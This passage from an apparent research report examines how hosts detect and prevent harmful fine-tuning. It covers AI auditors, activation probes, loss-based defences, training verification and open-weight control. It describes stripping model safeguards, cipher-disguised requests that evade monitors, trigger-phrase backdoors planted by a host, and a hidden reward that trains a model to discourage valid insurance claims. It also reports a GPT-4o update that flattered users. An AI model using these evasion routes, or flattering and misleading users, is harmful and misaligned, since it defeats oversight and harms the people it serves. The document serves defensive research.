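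The team fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service, eight on harmful data and five on harmless data, and confirmed that the eight would answer dangerous requests. OpenAI's public moderation model flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets. In one of the others, it flagged only examples outside the harmful part. Yet it flags almost 11 percent of the examples in HelpSteer, a public dataset that the team used for one of the harmless fine-tuning jobs.

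Each model went through 20 separate audits with each set of tools, giving 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows the share of harmful-job audits that scored above the cut-off, which depends on how many false alarms the host will accept.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
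| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Dataset only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Dataset, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Dataset, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Dataset, questions, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
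| All of these and short programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The auditor caught 56.2 percent of the harmful jobs at a 1 percent false positive rate when it had all its tools and a cut-off of 9. It caught 23.1 percent with the dataset alone and 19.4 percent with the standard benchmark alone. The benchmark does badly because several of the harmful models respond normally to ordinary questions. An auditor that has read the training data knows better what to ask. The auditor caught each of the eight harmful jobs at least some of the time, and in many cases its report also explained what the data was for.

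These percentages are uncertain because a 1 percent false-alarm rate allows only one false alarm in the 100 harmless audits, which cover just five jobs. If the host accepts no false alarms, detection with all tools falls from 56.2 to 6.2 percent. Without the short programs, detection is only 4.2 percent at the 1 percent rate, although the two sets of tools do about equally well at 5 percent. One tool is unlikely to matter that much, so a few harmless audits probably got very high scores by chance and raised the cut-off.

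Repeatedly auditing the same five jobs is also weak evidence of how often other customers would set off false alarms. Even if a host audited five randomly chosen harmless jobs and flagged none, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. However, the team deliberately included difficult harmless jobs, such as one in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, so ordinary customers might set off fewer alarms.

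Pooling several audits of the same job seems to improve detection. In one version, ten auditors investigate the job separately, and another reads their reports, checks further and gives the final score. When auditors could only read the dataset and question the models, this version caught 49.4 percent of harmful jobs with no false alarms, against 5.6 percent for a single auditor with the same tools. A single audit of this kind took several minutes and cost about $1, so eleven would cost roughly a tenth as much as the average fine-tuning job, which cost $120.

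A more capable auditor would not necessarily fix the false alarms. When Egler and colleagues tried other models as the auditor, Claude was best at getting harmful answers from the harmful models, but it also gave harmless jobs higher scores. A good enough auditor can get almost any model to misbehave. The tests used techniques that were already public, and the researchers expect people who know about the auditor to try to mislead it, though their own attempts to distract it failed.

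### What the host does with a flag

Probably very few fine-tuning customers mean harm, so most flags will be wrong even if the detector is good. Suppose a host runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful. The auditor with all its tools, which catches 56.2% of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, would catch about 6 of the harmful jobs, miss the other 4, and flag about 100 harmless ones. About one flag in 19 would be correct (5.6 out of 105.5).

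A person then has to review each flag. If each review takes two hours and costs the host $100 an hour, the total comes to about $21,000, or nearly $4,000 for every harmful job found. The audits would add at least $10,000, and probably more, since the $1 price applies to audits with fewer tools. A large host could afford this, since the 10,000 jobs would have brought in $1.2 million at $120 each.

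The reviews would also delay about 100 honest customers while a reviewer read their training data, which might be patient notes or records of policyholders' losses, and which the host may have promised not to look at. If the host instead blocked every flagged job without review, it would turn away about 18 honest customers for each harmful one.

Still, a flag raises the chance that a job is harmful from one in 1,000 to one in 19. That makes it useful for deciding which jobs a person should review, but not enough on its own to reject one. These figures depend on how common harmful jobs are. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were harmful, more than a third of the flags would be right. Outsiders don't know the true share, and hosts can count only the cases they catch.

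*Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which looks for bad behaviour planted in a single task, tested for false alarms on a wider range of harmless jobs. It audited 48 clean models three times and flagged one, two and one of them, an average of 2.8 percent, or about 280 false alarms in 10,000 jobs. One clean model was flagged all three times, so repeating the audit would not have cleared it. This model had learned to write sentences from tables of data and used the word "record" in at least 89 of 90 answers, whereas the original model never used it. The method isn't told which tasks a model was trained on, so it couldn't distinguish a habit learned from the task from planted content. A host with the training file could quickly check which it was.

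### Harmless data that weakens a model

Some of the AI auditor's false alarms correctly identified a risk in the model, even though the customer meant no harm. The Kashmiri model sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. Another job with no harmful intent, which used insecure code written for teaching, could be useful to an attacker. The high scores for a dataset on proteins and disease, however, seem to be a mistake, since the auditor misclassified it as false medical information. The Kashmiri flag is a false alarm if the host is looking for bad intent, but it is correct if the host wants to know whether the model is safe to release. The customer would probably want to know about it too.

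Accidental damage of this kind seems to be common. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two widely used sets of ordinary questions and answers, from which earlier researchers had removed anything about safety. Fine-tuning on either dataset substantially raised the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled.

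Training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions did far less damage. The loss of safeguards therefore seems to come from the new material in the data, not from the training process itself. This is awkward for hosts because customers pay to teach the model new material.

In the same experiment on OpenAI's service, GPT-4o-mini instead fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning than before. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during training or while the model is in use, but they couldn't see which. This is modest evidence that a managed service protects customers from accidents better than an open framework does, at least when the customer doesn't add safety data. The protection was incomplete, because the fine-tuned model sometimes wrote threats and insults that the original had not.

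OpenAI's monitoring also produced a false alarm. Partway through the experiment, the company warned the researchers that their account was generating material for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the 440 test requests ask for political persuasion. The researchers couldn't resolve the matter in time and ran the remaining tests without those ten. A host may mistake an outside auditor's tests of a model for actual misuse.

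### Scores that change from run to run

A host that blocks models above a set level of harmfulness needs a reliable score. Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of model and data five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, the Llama model fulfilled 73 percent of the 440 unsafe requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. A threshold between those scores would approve one model and block the other.

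Randomness affects a host's safety tests in two ways. A model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same model can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. A host can average out this variation by repeating the test. Training is also random, so two runs with different seeds produce different models, and one may be less safe than the other. Retesting can't remove that difference, and a pass for one model is weak evidence that the other is safe.

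Repeating the test takes time as well. In a log that Fraser and colleagues published, OpenAI spent 42 minutes training a model and 13 minutes testing it. At that rate, five rounds of testing would take 65 minutes, longer than the training.

Randomness in the scores also helps customers who keep resubmitting. If a borderline dataset has a 20 percent chance of producing a model that passes, a customer who submits it five times has a 67 percent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵). Some of the honest developers whose jobs failed at OpenAI were advised to wait and try again. A host can reduce this problem by setting the pass mark well below the level it considers dangerous and counting a customer's earlier failures as evidence. Both measures would block more harmless jobs.

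The size of the test also matters. *CANARY* (2026) trained a model on data that included harmful medical advice and then checked its answers to 30 prompts. The check found no harmful answers until the bad advice made up 7.5 percent of the data, when four of the 30 were harmful. The insurer's bonus would produce something close to this, bad advice in an ordinary tone, and a host that asked 30 general questions could easily miss it.

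### Reading the model's internal activity

Hosts can also use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer produces for every token. A probe can learn to predict from these activations whether a request is harmful, and running it alongside the model takes very little extra compute.

Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested probes on models that had learned to handle disguised harmful requests. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B for ordinary and harmful purposes, and trained one probe on activations from a middle layer of several copies, which lets the same probe work on a customer's new model. They compared the probe with three other monitors.

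- OpenAI's moderation model, which reads only the text, caught almost none of the disguised requests.
- A separate large model, with instructions to watch for hidden messages, caught between 46 and 100 percent, depending on the disguise.
- The fine-tuned model itself, when asked to judge the requests, caught between 87 and nearly 100 percent. But a customer who controls the training data could also train it to judge badly.
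- The probe caught at least 96.8 percent of every kind, including kinds that were missing from its training, and averaged over 99 percent.

On models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, the probe was right at least 99.6 percent of the time. The base rate matters here too, because this monitor checks every request rather than every fine-tuning job. An error rate of 0.4 percent would mean 4,000 mistakes per million requests, so the host would do better to look for accounts with many flags than to act on a single flag.

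Harmful fine-tuning apparently doesn't erase a model's internal information about whether a request is harmful. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models on harmful data until they complied with more than 96 percent of the requests in a test of malicious coding. Probes on the models' late layers could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. However, the researchers trained a new probe for each model, which is easier than making an existing probe work on a new model.

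Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against people who know about it and try to avoid it. They found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on disguised requests, but that adding even one kind of disguise to its training helped a great deal. The host therefore needs some idea of what to look for when training a probe.

Other detectors examine the job before anyone uses the model. The one in *CANARY* also reads internal activity, and gave no signal for a harmless change to a legal persona or for training on random text. A detector that reacted to every kind of fine-tuning would be useless to a host. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) looks for signs of harmful training in the changes to the weights, using training data that is between 1 and 100 percent harmful. One of its tests compares models trained to comply with harmful requests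 against matched models trained to refuse them, to check that the detector responds to what the model learned and not just to dangerous subject matter in the file.

A monitor on live requests works only while the host runs the model, so a Tinker customer can avoid it by exporting the weights and running them elsewhere. The host could check the weights before export, or anyone with both the original and fine-tuned versions could check them later.

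### Changing the training procedure

A host doesn't have to find the harmful examples if it can stop them from doing damage. Tian and colleagues propose a defence called SAFEHOLD, which adds two terms to the quantity that training minimises:

*L* = *L*(customer's data) + 0.6 × *L*(first word) + 1.0 × *L*(full refusal)

Before training, the host picks eight harmful requests and writes one standard refusal. At each step, the "first word" term measures how far the model's probabilities for the start of its answer to those requests have moved from the original model's. The "full refusal" term measures how low a probability the model now assigns to the whole refusal. Both terms counteract the effect of the customer's data on the weights.

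The researchers included the whole refusal because an answer that opens with a refusal often goes on to include harmful content. They examined 68 requests for which one harmfully trained model had a 60 to 90 percent probability of opening with a refusal. In 52 cases, the answer still included harmful content.

SAFEHOLD was tested on five models, each trained on 300 harmful examples. Before any fine-tuning, the models complied with an average of 52 percent of malicious coding requests. Ordinary training on the harmful data raised this to 95.08 percent, while training with SAFEHOLD lowered it to 23.05 percent. Results varied widely between models, and the one from Mistral still complied with 39 percent of requests after training with SAFEHOLD. The protected models also did better on a standard programming test than the unprotected ones. However, doubling or halving the weight on the refusal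 term made the average result worse on all five models. The results also come from a single training seed, which is a weakness given what Fraser and colleagues found about seeds.

An earlier defence shows how much such results depend on the test. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) keep the model's final internal state on a few harmful requests close to the original model's. They argue that earlier defences failed because they limited how much the weights could change, when even small changes can make a large model harmful. In their tests, where one training example in ten was harmful, the defence cut the average share of harmful answers from 70.7 to 5.68 percent. Accuracy on customers' tasks hardly changed, and training took about 7 percent more computation. When Tian and colleagues tried the same defence on wholly harmful data, with more aggressive training settings and different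 test questions, the models still complied with 73.06 percent of requests.

A good result for SAFEHOLD in its inventors' own tests deserves the same suspicion until someone else reproduces it. Lu and colleagues also note that their method can only preserve safeguards the original model already has.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, instead make the model learn less from suspicious examples. The host first prepares the model so that harmful data has little pull on its weights. Then, during the customer's job, it scores each example by comparing two probabilities:

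*r* = log( *p*(customer's answer) / *p*(standard refusal) )

The score *r* is low when the model is more likely to refuse than to give the customer's answer. The host turns the scores in each batch into weights proportional to e^(*r*/τ) that add up to 1, where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. For example, if τ is 1 and a batch has two examples with scores of 2 and −1, their weights are about 0.95 and 0.05, so the model learns almost entirely from the first.

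When one in five training examples was harmful, this method cut the average share of harmful answers from 33.57 to 7.04 percent and slightly improved accuracy on the customers' tasks. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions included in that average, 24.18 percent of answers were still harmful, about twice as many as with an older defence. Many customers teach a model tasks that are more like these instructions than like the sorting and arithmetic tasks on which the method did best.

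None of these defenses would stop the insurer from training a model on its two thousand questions. If the firm wrote the discouraging answers itself and used supervised fine-tuning, the model would assign a polite answer about storm damage a far higher probability than a refusal, so Nguyen and colleagues' method would let it learn from those answers without restriction. SAFEHOLD and *Safety Anchor* preserve refusals, but the insurer doesn't need to remove any.

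All three defences need a host that controls the training procedure. A managed service has that control, and Thinking Machines Lab could in principle add a safety term of its own to Tinker jobs. But customers choose Tinker because they can specify the loss themselves, and a hidden extra term is just what an audit of the host ought to uncover. The company would have to announce it and explain how it affected customers' results. With an open framework, the user decides whether to include the term. A hospital worried about accidents might well do so, while anybody who wanted a harmful model would leave it out. (Some developers try to build resistance into weights before publishing them, which is a harder problem.)

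### Reinforcement jobs

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. All 13 models in Egler and colleagues' study came from supervised jobs, so a host can't use the 56.2 percent figure to predict results for reinforcement jobs. In reinforcement jobs, the model writes its own answers during training, so a filter or an auditor may have no harmful answers to check beforehand.

Existing defences may not work against reinforcement learning either. *Token Buncher* (2025) notes that most research on harmful fine-tuning assumes a supervised job, and cites early experiments in which defences built on that assumption failed against reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues' weights, for example, depend on the answer the customer submitted. In a reinforcement learning job, a host would have to apply them to answers the model wrote, which their paper doesn't test.

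On a managed service, an auditor could examine the grader, the stored answers and scores, and the checkpoints. Egler and colleagues' auditor had none of these, so a host that wanted to rely on them would have to measure the detection rate itself.

Tinker would have the answers and most of the advantage values, but not the grader. One pass through two thousand questions, with eight answers to each, yields 16,000 answers. If discouraging answers consistently scored higher than equally accurate encouraging ones, the pattern should be easy to measure with that many examples. But a person or an auditing program would first have to come up with the idea of sorting the answers by whether they discourage a claim.

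## Whether outsiders can verify what was trained

An auditor who sorts a Tinker job's answers to look for a hidden bonus assumes that the host trained the model as instructed. Customers of managed services must make the same assumption with less evidence, because they never receive the weights. If the insurer's model gives bad answers, neither the insurer nor a regulator can easily tell whether the grader or the host caused them.

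### How a host could depart from the stated job

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) lists several ways a host could cheat. It could train less than the customer paid for. In the paper's example, a customer buys three passes over 100,000 examples and gets one pass over 50,000, a sixth of the work. The host could also start from a cheaper model or switch to one partway through. A malicious employee could add examples that make the model misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase, then delete them from the dataset after training. Later, the host could serve a cheaper model than the one it fine-tuned, reuse stored answers, or alter the answers it sends.

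These cases are hypothetical, though an accidental software fault could have some of the same effects. Ordinary tests may not reveal them. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tampered with a 10,000-step training run of Qwen3-4B, using 100 steps for each of ten examples whose answers they wanted to change. All ten answers changed, but the model's overall next-token prediction accuracy differed from that of an untampered run by only 0.024 percentage points.

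### Why retraining doesn't settle it

Outsiders can't reliably verify training by repeating it and comparing the weights. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that two honest runs from different random starting points end with different and equally valid weights. Reusing the same random seeds fixes that problem, but rounding can still make the weights differ. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because the computer rounds −10²⁰ + 1 to −10²⁰.

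GPUs split large sums among many processors, and different GPUs add the pieces in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even the same hardware can give different results if it schedules the work differently, and that small discrepancies can build up over a run. An honest host could therefore fail a check that requires an exact match.

The discrepancies stay small over a few steps, so researchers check short stretches instead. The host saves checkpoints as it trains and publishes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The checker chooses which stretches to repeat only after the hashes are published. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each stretch, trains on the same data for the same number of steps, and compares the result with the host's, allowing for rounding.

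If a host fakes a share *s* of the run and the checker repeats *k* random stretches, the chance of catching it is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. If the host faked a tenth of the run, repeating 29 stretches gives a 95 percent chance of catching it. If it faked one stretch in a thousand, the checker would need to repeat about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling therefore usually catches a host that skimps on the work but is likely to miss one small, deliberate change.

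Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues also tried a check that takes less computation, comparing statistics from the training log with those of an honest run. It missed fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics, which were caught only by repeating stretches of the training. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the checker also trained a reference model. It rejected up to 4.4 percent of honest runs. The models tested had at most 500,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than the smallest models on Tinker.

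### Checking a closed model in pieces

A customer of a closed model can't repeat even a short stretch of the training run, because it isn't given access to the weights. Jin and colleagues instead run the check on the host's side in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. Their enclave has only 16 GB of memory, too little to train a large language model, so they divide the run by layer as well as by time.

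1. The host publishes a hash of the base model before it signs any fine-tuning contract. The customer makes its own hash of the training data.
2. The host trains on ordinary GPUs. It groups the work into blocks, such as four layers over eight training steps, and saves the numbers that enter and leave each block, along with the weights at the start and end. It sends the customer hashes of all of these.
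3. After training, the customer chooses which blocks to check.
4. The enclave loads a block, confirms that the saved numbers match the hashes, and repeats the calculation.
5. If the result agrees with the host's to within rounding error, the block passes. The customer learns the verdict but never sees the weights.

Each block's output is the next block's input, so the blocks form a chain that starts from the published base model and the customer's data. A host that fakes one block has to make it consistent with the blocks before and after it, which the customer might also check.

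The team measured the overhead on 2,048 examples, about as many as in the insurer's file. Training took 11 to 28 percent longer for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 18 to 36 percent longer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The overhead was higher with smaller blocks. The host also had to store 131 to 304 GB of records.

With the block size above, the Llama run has 128 blocks. Checking 5 percent of them, about seven, has a 99.3 percent chance of catching a host that skipped half the training steps and an 87.3 percent chance if it skipped a quarter. An enclave needs 48 seconds per block, so checking seven blocks one after another takes nearly six minutes, compared with 76 seconds for the training. But several enclaves can check blocks at the same time, and they don't need GPUs.

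The customer can improve its odds by deciding which kind of tampering to look for. If the host replaced a tenth of the training examples, checking a fifth of all blocks at random would catch it 35.9 percent of the time, while checking a tenth of the blocks where data enters the model would catch it 97.8 percent of the time. A host that directly edits the weights in a single block is harder to catch, because a customer who checks half the blocks has a 50 percent chance of finding the edit and must check every block to be certain.

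The same method can show that the host is serving the right model. The host saves a few megabytes of intermediate results for each answer, which adds about 10 percent to the response time. The enclave can later check an answer in 5 to 30 seconds. But bfloat16, a compact number format common in language models, rounds so coarsely that deliberate changes could pass as rounding error. Jin and colleagues recommend at least float32 for these checks, which takes twice the memory. The insurer could then be confident in the answers it received, but a policyholder would still have to trust the insurer to pass them on unchanged.

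A pass shows only that the host followed its instructions, not that the instructions were acceptable. A host that faithfully trained on the insurer's discouragement bonus would pass. The published tests also cover only training on fixed examples, so they don't show how to check the answers and the grader in a reinforcement learning job.

### Reruns by a committee or regulator

With open weights, the checker can get the whole model and doesn't need an enclave. Su and colleagues have a five-member committee rerun randomly chosen segments of a hosted training run and compare the gradients with the host's. The researchers first measure how much gradients differ between honest runs on different GPUs, and treat a much larger difference as tampering. In their tests, the method caught every altered segment that the committee checked, including ones where the host had skipped a tenth of a batch, reused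 old gradients or secretly used lower precision.

Repeating 5 percent of a run added 14.3 percent to the computing cost, excluding the initial measurements. A 5 percent check would miss a single altered stretch 19 times out of 20, so the host also puts down a deposit, about $493 in the paper's example, that it loses if it fails the check. The deposit deters a host motivated by money more than it deters one determined to plant something in a model. The cost estimate comes from training only 25 million of a model's 4 billion parameters. The biggest drawback for the insurer is probably that committee members see the training data, including policyholders' questions.

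*Verde* (2025) has several providers run the same job and settles disagreements by rerunning small segments. This takes at least twice as much computation as a single run, but less than ten times as much. Honest providers must get exactly the same result, so the system makes every machine add numbers in the same order.

A regulator could check the training instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a developer give the full record of a training run to a data centre that both sides trust, which would rerun parts of the training. This could verify the model's design, settings and data without making them public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a developer could join segments from different runs and present them as one, so the checker also needs to test that the segments come from the same run. Both reports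 are about agreements between countries, but an insurance regulator could apply the same idea to a much smaller job.

### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies this to LoRA fine-tuning, proving that the model's predictions, the gradients and the change to the weights in a training step were computed correctly. Such a proof can cover every step, so a host can't count on some steps going unchecked.

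The difficulty is how long the proof takes to produce. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step on an image model with 10 million parameters. One pass through the insurer's two thousand questions, 16 at a time, takes 125 steps. At that rate, the proof would take about 31 hours for a model roughly 800 times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

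*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step of 2,048 tokens. If four of the insurer's questions fit in each step, one pass would take between two and a half and four and a half hours to prove. The method replaces some of the model's functions with approximations that are easier to prove, which makes the model's predictions slightly worse. LoRA trains far fewer values than full training, which may explain some of the improvement. A gain this large still needs independent confirmation.

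Liang and colleagues prove how the finished model scores on a test, not how it was trained. The auditor chooses what to measure, and the host then commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test questions only after that, so the host can't train the model to pass. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a 512-token test, they estimate that the proof takes 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. Committing to the weights takes about another half an hour, once per model. They reached the estimate by adding up the times of operations they ran separately on artificial data, so a complete proof may take longer.

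A regulator investigating the insurer could write new questions about valid claims and measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answers, without seeing the weights. This test might be more useful to the regulator than a proof of training, but it would not show what training produced those answers. The regulator would also need evidence that policyholders were using the same model.

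### Secure hardware

Confidential computing can hide a customer's job from the company that owns the machine, and it can also show the customer what software the machine is running. When a protected machine starts, its hardware measures the loaded software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The customer can check this signed statement, called an attestation, before sending any data. The attestation only identifies the software, so if a host ran private training code this way, someone independent would still have to read the code to know what it did.

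Jin and colleagues considered it impractical to run a whole training job inside secure hardware. In their processor-based enclave, a small vision model took 211 seconds to train instead of 7. Newer GPUs with built-in protection have largely removed this slowdown for jobs that fit on one machine. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on eight Nvidia B200s with the protection on and off. With it on, a model with 41 billion parameters took 13 percent longer per step, or 24 percent longer in a more compact number format, because the GPUs had to encrypt everything they sent each other.

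Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which benefits if the measured slowdown is small, and they tested speed but not whether the protection works. Su and colleagues cite research showing that AI programs in secure hardware can still be vulnerable to attack. Training across several machines would probably slow down more, because the protection blocks the usual direct connection between GPUs and the network. Older hardware also protects less. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs.

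The choice between these methods also depends on who does the checking and what they are allowed to see.

| Method | What a pass shows | Who can check | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks repeated in an enclave | The checked blocks followed the stated job | The customer, through the host's enclave | The weights, from the customer |
| Stretches repeated by outsiders | The checked stretches followed the stated job | A committee or regulator with the full records | Nothing, from the checker |
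| Proof of training | Every proved step was correct | Anyone with the proof | Weights and training data |
| Proof of a test score | The committed model got that score | The auditor who set the questions | Weights and training data |
| Whole job in secure hardware | A known program ran on a protected machine | Anyone who trusts the chip's maker and knows the program | Data and weights, from the machine's operator |

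### What a customer can demand today

Thinking Machines Lab doesn't commit to any of these checks in Tinker's published terms. By October 2026 it had added an audit-log API, which lets a customer's administrators retrieve activity records automatically, as part of its access controls, which also include single sign-on and role-based permissions. An insurer could use the log to investigate its own staff's use of the service, but Thinking Machines Lab writes the log, so it isn't independent evidence of how the company trained a model.

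The data processing agreement in Thinking Machines Lab's service terms gives customers a limited right to audit the company. They can audit it once every 12 months, with 30 days' notice, and only after both sides agree on the scope. The auditor needs the company's approval and must keep the findings confidential. Where privacy law allows, the company can instead arrange and pay for an independent assessment.

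The audit covers the company's duties on personal data, such as security, deletion and the use of subcontractors. An auditor could ask what the company sends to OpenAI's moderation service, which is on its list of subcontractors. The agreement requires the company to process personal data only on the customer's documented instructions. If the training data included policyholders' details, the insurer could argue that a secretly altered training run broke this rule. But the company would have to agree to include the alleged breach in the audit, and the agreement doesn't require it to keep records that would let an auditor repeat the run.

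Customers who find a fault may receive little compensation. The company provides the service "as is" and, with exceptions such as fraud and gross negligence, limits its liability to the past year's fees or $100, whichever is greater.

A Tinker customer can do some checking without the company's permission, because the customer's own program chose every batch of data and the original weights are usually public. The customer could save checkpoints during training, repeat a few steps on its own GPUs and see whether the results match within a rounding tolerance. This would require a compatible copy of the optimiser's internal state and, for the largest models, the expensive hardware that the customer was using Tinker to do without.

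An auditor with records from both the insurer and the host could also check the grader. Suppose the insurer deleted the line about discouraging claims before handing the grader over. The auditor could score the answers again with this version, calculate the advantages and compare them with those the insurer had sent to Tinker. If the edited grader gave two answers equal marks, but the insurer had sent an advantage 0.1 higher for the one that discouraged a claim, the insurer must have used a different grader. This check wouldn't require new cryptography, but the host would have to keep records of the calls and have a legal basis for sharing them.

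### A training run that anyone can repeat

Open projects such as Apertus and Instella publish their data, code and checkpoints, but that alone doesn't prove that the published data produced the published model. To let outsiders check this, *OPEN-1B* (2026) releases a language model with its full pretraining dataset, every intermediate checkpoint, the training code and a program for auditing the run. Its developers also fixed the order of the calculations inside each GPU, the order of the data and the way the machines combined their results, so anyone can repeat any single step on one ordinary machine and should get the same numbers, down to the last bit.

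Requiring a repeated training step to match the original exactly removes the rounding tolerance that could conceal a small change, so a step that used undisclosed data would fail the check. But each successful check verifies only that step, and checking every step means repeating the whole computation. *OPEN-1B* is also a small model trained from scratch. An insurer that fine-tuned Llama in the same way could prove what it had added, but not what Meta had put into the original.

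Larger releases often leave out something needed to repeat the training. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model whose developers published the weights and training code, but users have to supply their own data. The developers kept the detailed logs and training records. An outsider can follow the same procedure to build a similar model but can't confirm how the developers made theirs.

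The insurer couldn't publish policyholders' questions either, but it could keep a repeatable record of a job on its own machines and show it to an auditor in confidence. Scoring the answers again would still expose a grader with a missing line. But the insurer would now control all the records, so it could train a second model honestly and hand over the records of that run instead. The auditor would have to confirm that the final checkpoint matched the model answering policyholders. Half the marks come from a language model that judges the explanations, so the auditor would need that exact model too. Getting it may be impossible if it ran on a service that has since retired it.

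## Whether control survives once weights can be downloaded

The insurer could train on Tinker, then download the finished weights and answer policyholders from its own server. Or it could start from public weights and never open an account with a host. Either way, no host could switch off the resulting model.

### What ends and what remains

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up a host's controls, including the power to withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on open-weight models, illustrate why that power matters with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not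 do the same for copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that people have already downloaded.

A customer who exports a fine-tuned checkpoint leaves more of a trail than one who starts from public weights.

| Control | After a customer exports a checkpoint | If the customer starts from public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the customer | The host still has the account record | No host has a record, though a cloud company may know who rented the machines |
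| Screening data and testing the model | Possible only before the export | Not possible |
| Filtering and logging use | Ends | Not possible |
| Suspending the customer | Stops further training but not the exported copy | Not possible |
| Enforcing contract or licence terms | Possible if the host learns of a breach | Possible if the developer learns of a breach |
| Removing the model from a distribution site | Possible if the customer publishes it there | The same; removing the original stops only new downloads |

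The account record could still help an investigation. If a complaint led a regulator to the insurer, Thinking Machines Lab might still have the training data. If it had also kept the final checkpoint, the regulator could check whether the insurer's server was running the same model. But an account record doesn't always identify the right person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The records for that key would have pointed first to the company whose key was stolen.

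A host keeps more control if the original model stays closed, because a customer with the LoRA file would still have to run it on the host's machines. This would rarely apply on Tinker.

Large models also keep many users dependent on hardware they don't own. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists a minimum of 2 terabytes of GPU memory for the full version, for example 16 Nvidia H200 chips. A compressed version needs 600 gigabytes. Most Inkling users will therefore rent GPUs or use a company that runs the model for them. Those companies can monitor and suspend users, but a user whom one company turns away can try another. A small model that explains home insurance policies would need far less hardware.

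Sites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, can require users to accept terms before downloading and can take models down. Removal makes a model harder to get but doesn't affect existing copies, and someone with a copy can upload it again under another name.

Removing models from distribution sites probably does most to stop people who can't fine-tune a model themselves. According to Casper and colleagues, developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Someone who can't do this may depend on finding one of these models. The insurer wouldn't, and it has no reason to publish its own model, so no distribution site could remove it.

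### How much misuse a host prevents

A host that refuses a harmful job prevents misuse only if the customer doesn't succeed somewhere else. Suppose *N* people would misuse fine-tuning if the host did nothing. The host stops a share *d* of them, and a share *s* of those it stops succeed elsewhere. The host has then stopped *dN* people, but *dsN* of them go on to misuse another model, so misuse falls by *dN* − *dsN*. As a share of the original misuse, that is

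*d*(1 − *s*).

If *d* is 0.5, misuse falls by 5 percent when *s* is 0.9 and by 40 percent when *s* is 0.2. These figures are illustrative, though a *d* of 0.5 is close to the 56 percent that the AI auditor built on Claude achieved with all its tools. A host can't easily measure *s*, because it doesn't see what people do after it turns them away.

The formula also implies that better screening is worth more when *s* is low. A perfect detector would reduce misuse by 80 percent with *s* at 0.2, but by only 10 percent with *s* at 0.9. A host's existing detector would also achieve a 10 percent reduction if *s* fell from 0.9 to 0.8.

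The calculation assumes that people do as much harm elsewhere as they would have done on the host. They may do less if they have to use a weaker model. If each does only a fraction *h* of the harm, total harm falls by *d*(1 − *sh*). With *d* at 0.5, *s* at 0.9 and *h* at 0.5, the reduction is 27.5 percent instead of 5 percent. A host's refusal can therefore be worthwhile even when nearly everyone it refuses finds an alternative.

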